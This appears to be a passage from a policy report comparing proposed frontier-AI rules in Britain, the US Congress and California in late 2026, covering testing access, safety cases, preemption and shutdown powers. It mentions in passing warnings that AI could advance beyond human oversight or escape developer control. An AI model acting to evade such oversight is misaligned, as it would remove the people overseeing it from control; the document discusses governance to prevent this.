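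The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs found ten gaps in Britain's rules and made recommendations on each. The table compares the gaps with Britain's current position and with SB 53.

| Gap the committee found | Britain now | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | None in law | Defines catastrophic risk but sets no limit on it |
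| No legal power to obtain access to models | AISI tests by agreement | No power |
| No independent check of safety claims | Only what companies allow | Companies describe any outside assessment |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | No specific duty | Companies describe their approach and send the state summaries |
| No proof of safety before release | No duty | A report by release day, but no proof of safety |
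| No compulsory incident reports | No duty designed for AI developers | Reports on a narrow set of incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | No specific power | No power |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | No specific duty | No special rule for open weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | General law | General law, and fines that the state can seek |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | General employment law | Specific protection for some safety staff |

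The committee was more concerned that officials have no right to see, check or stop what companies build than that companies publish too little. None of the ten gaps it listed is simply a lack of published documents, so a British copy of SB 53 would leave most of them open.

Several of the gaps need to be closed together. If Parliament gave AISI a right to test every frontier model but changed nothing else, AISI could find that a model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon, and the company could disagree and release it. Officials would have no agreed limit to cite and no power to intervene. The committee says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

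AISI's access to models depends on goodwill. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that this arrangement has come under threat. They still consider AISI highly effective, partly because its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

A legal right to test models might give AISI less access than it now gets from a cooperative company such as OpenAI, which has supplied helpful-only models. A company that resented the duty could provide only its ordinary product, and only for a week. A useful law would therefore have to specify the model version, the time allowed for testing, the tools, and whether the company must turn off its safeguards.

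Enforcement would be harder still. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, but that would hurt British customers as well as the developer. The threat of a ban would work best on companies that earn a lot in Britain or employ many people there, such as Google DeepMind.

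Testing a model does not show whether a company followed its own policy, so the committee treats the lack of independent verification as a separate problem. It also sees a business opportunity, because Britain already has experts in AI testing who could sell their services abroad. That could ease the shortage of qualified auditors, but it could also give the government a reason to design rules that suit British exporters.

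At present, a critic usually has to show that a model is dangerous. A rule requiring evidence of safety before release would make the developer show that the model is safe enough. Britain already requires such evidence from offshore oil operators. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Parliament and ministers replaced many detailed rules with "safety cases". An operator must identify the major hazards on its platform, explain how it controls them, and have the regulator accept the case before starting work.

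The oil industry's method would spare an AI regulator from having to keep rewriting technical rules. But engineers understand how gas leaks and burns far better than anyone understands how a frontier model will behave, so the regulator could easily receive a long, well-written safety case and have no reliable way to test its main assumptions. It would also need a definition of acceptable risk to tell a company how much evidence was enough.

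A regulator can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, so checks on open-weight models are of little use unless they come before release. Chinese developers publish many of these models and have little reason to wait for British approval, so this is probably the gap that Parliament can do least about alone.

The committee does not think that filling the gaps one at a time would be enough, so it proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would differ most from a disclosure law. A company that published a reckless policy and followed it carefully would comply with SB 53's central duty but could breach a duty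 to prevent harm.

The MPs argue that their proposals would help growth because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. They cite estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The argument is plausible, but the estimates are about AI in general and don't show that safety laws would increase trust or that more trust would produce the extra output.

### Burnham's four principles

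The government had not formally replied to the committee by early December. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, which would make the deadline 18 January 2027. Burnham responded informally on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. He set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good.

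The principle on verification goes further than anything in Britain's existing agreements. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham wants independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check how developers manage risks. The American nuclear regulator similarly keeps its own inspectors at every working nuclear power plant. An inspector on site can see how staff behave on an ordinary day, which a visiting auditor often cannot. The regulator moves its inspectors to other plants after several years to stop them growing too close to the people they inspect, and AI inspectors would need a similar rule.

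Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, to continue during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) likewise reported his statement as a call for urgent international agreement. Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the report by Byrne's committee. The two overlap on incidents and verification, but principles for a summit give AISI no new right to test models. The committee has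 also asked for evidence on a global convention.

### Congress and the power to override the states

In the United States, the argument over federal rules is largely about preemption. A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. States can add to a federal standard if Congress sets it as a minimum, but not if Congress sets it as a maximum.

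Congress has found preemption much harder to pass without accompanying federal safety rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

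The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require developers to publish safety documents and submit to audits, and would let federal officials write detailed rules. In return, it would override state law on the subject for three years.

Bullock wants an agency to have rulemaking power because it could stop companies from meeting disclosure requirements with short, vague documents. But officials with that power can usually weaken the requirements as well as strengthen them.

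The White House has already had CAISI pause its public reports on models, and an agency under similar pressure might write weak rules or none. New York's new office has a similar power to write rules and answers to a different government, so a federal law that overrode New York's would leave the public relying on a single agency to write them.

Flaws in AI laws can also emerge in much less than three years. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the Hugging Face attack exposed the limits of its definition of an incident. If a three-year override began in July 2027, states could not fix a similar problem until July 2030. Illinois would lose the first two years of its compulsory audits, and perhaps part of a third, although the federal draft would replace them with more frequent ones.

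California is suing OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A narrow federal preemption clause would leave those laws in force, but a broad one might let developers argue that Congress had blocked such lawsuits.

Supporters of regulation objected to the draft mainly because it would replace existing laws with federal rules that officials have not yet written. Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Encode and other campaign groups want Congress to set a strong minimum and leave states free to go further. They also want government to set binding safety standards, because they think transparency will keep falling short without them.

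Opponents of regulation have almost the opposite complaint. Londono of the Cato Institute wants a single federal statute to end the patchwork of state laws, but this draft would end it only temporarily. The draft would also require licensed auditors and audits every six months, which no state requires. A developer that already uses one set of documents for all three states could reasonably prefer the present system.

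The time limit is a compromise between these views. Its advantage is that Congress would have to look at the evidence again after three years instead of leaving weak rules in place indefinitely. But Congress often misses deadlines, and companies would have a strong interest in asking for an extension.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been formally introduced in the House, a step beyond the text that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment. Neither had become law by early December. Bills not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of either measure would probably have to start again with the members of the next Congress.

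Others want Congress to reorganise first. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee with members from both chambers to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research. A joint committee could avoid some of the rivalry between existing committees, but it would take time to set up.

### California considers stronger powers

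On 18 November 2026, the day that Byrne's committee reported, a California state report recommended going well beyond SB 53. It proposed that the state set baseline standards, that outsiders oversee developers continuously, and that government have the power to shut systems down.

Each recommendation addresses a different weakness in current law. SB 53 lets every company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a baseline would stop a company from meeting its legal duties with a weak policy. Continuous oversight would work better than an annual audit for companies that change their models every few weeks. A shutdown power would let the state act before a disaster, whereas the attorney general can now do little more than seek fines or ask a court for an order.

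In June 2025, the state's earlier experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach that left developers to decide how to manage their risks. The new proposals would take part of that decision away from developers. In a November study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues support building on the law and argue that California's choices will affect AI policy across the country and abroad.

California could enforce a shutdown order more easily than Britain could, because several leading developers have their headquarters, staff and managers in the state. But it would need a body better qualified to issue the order than the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports but was not set up to judge whether a model is about to escape its developer's control. Developers would also need a quick way to appeal, because a mistaken order could interrupt services for millions of people.

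A rule that set a minimum standard of conduct, such as protection against theft, would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that dictated what companies say.

The recommendations have no legal force. California's legislature opens a new two-year session on 7 December 2026, so bills to carry them out are at the start of the process. The bills would go to a new governor, because Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027. His successor may take a different view of strict rules.

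### The proposals compared

The table sets out the main proposals. For the October clause, it follows Smith's description.

| Proposal | What is published | What goes to government | Who checks | What government may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British clause, October 2026 | No duty described | Results of inspections and tests, and information about AI security incidents | Government inspectors, and developers under orders to test | No shutdown power described; sanctions for refusing to comply |
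| Sobel's amendment | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Data centres, and AI systems in them, in an emergency |
| Commons committee, November 2026 | Not one of its ten gaps | Access to models, safety evidence and incident reports | Independent verifiers, as well as AISI | Deployment of a dangerous model |
| Burnham's principles | What developers know about risks | Rapid incident reports | Independent experts, perhaps inside the companies | No specific power |
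| Great American AI Act draft | Safety documents | Incident reports and some audit findings | Auditors licensed by CAISI | No stated power over a model with inadequate safeguards |
| California report, November 2026 | SB 53's documents would continue | SB 53's confidential reports would continue | Continuous outside oversight | Systems that the state orders a developer to shut down |

The strongest disclosure requirements and the strongest government powers to intervene appear in different proposals. The federal draft sets detailed requirements for documents and audits but provides no clear way to halt an unsafe model. Sobel's amendment would give a minister a drastic power but no new way to learn when to use it, so the minister would still have to rely on what a company chose to report, what AISI happened to find, or the news.

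### A step, a substitute or enough

Supporters of publication disagree about what should follow it. Some, including Anthropic and the American Enterprise Institute, see it as a starting point, while campaigners such as Encode and Public Citizen want the next step taken now.

Others would be content for publication to replace stronger rules. After passing a disclosure law, a legislature can say it has acted, and companies can cite their published documents as a reason not to require licences. Campaigners see this danger in the federal draft, because Congress could take credit for national transparency while suspending the states' efforts to do more.

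A smaller group thinks good publication could achieve most of what is needed by itself. The Foundation for American Innovation comes close to this view with its proposal for published safety cases. Criticism from scientists could quickly expose a weak safety case, but it would not stop a company that had decided to go ahead.

Debate over AI regulation has continued since California enacted its disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025, despite fears that such a law would end it. Illinois added compulsory audits less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and California passed two further laws on auditors and then received proposals for shutdown powers. Britain still has no frontier AI law after three years of voluntary promises. Voluntary disclosure may be more likely than compulsory disclosure to take the place of regulation, because a legal duty at least gives officials a statute to amend.

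The main cause of the latest proposals was a series of incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face, and published documents contributed little. California's report recommending shutdown powers came out before the state had published its first annual summary of incidents under SB 53, due from January 2027. Supporters of disclosure had expected it to build up evidence for better laws, but politicians began asking for stronger laws before most of that evidence was available.

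The companies have also become more open to regulation. OpenAI, which opposed SB 53, now wants California to extend it, and Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of development and had said that intervention was needed.

These statements make it harder to dismiss stronger powers as an idea that only campaigners support, but companies risk little by making them before a law has been drafted. In June, Anthropic supported a power to block releases, but in September it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The companies' support will mean more if they accept a specific bill with deadlines and penalties.

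Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a serious danger could develop. If warning signs appear over several years, legislators can read what companies publish, learn from smaller incidents and add powers as needed, but a government that has to pass a law first will be too late if a model could become dangerous within weeks. AISI's letter makes the second possibility harder to ignore, though AISI stresses its own uncertainty.

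Advocates of light regulation reasonably reply that a power to stop models can also go wrong. The unpublished order against Fable 5 is a recent example. A law that gave government a shutdown power could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons within a few days.
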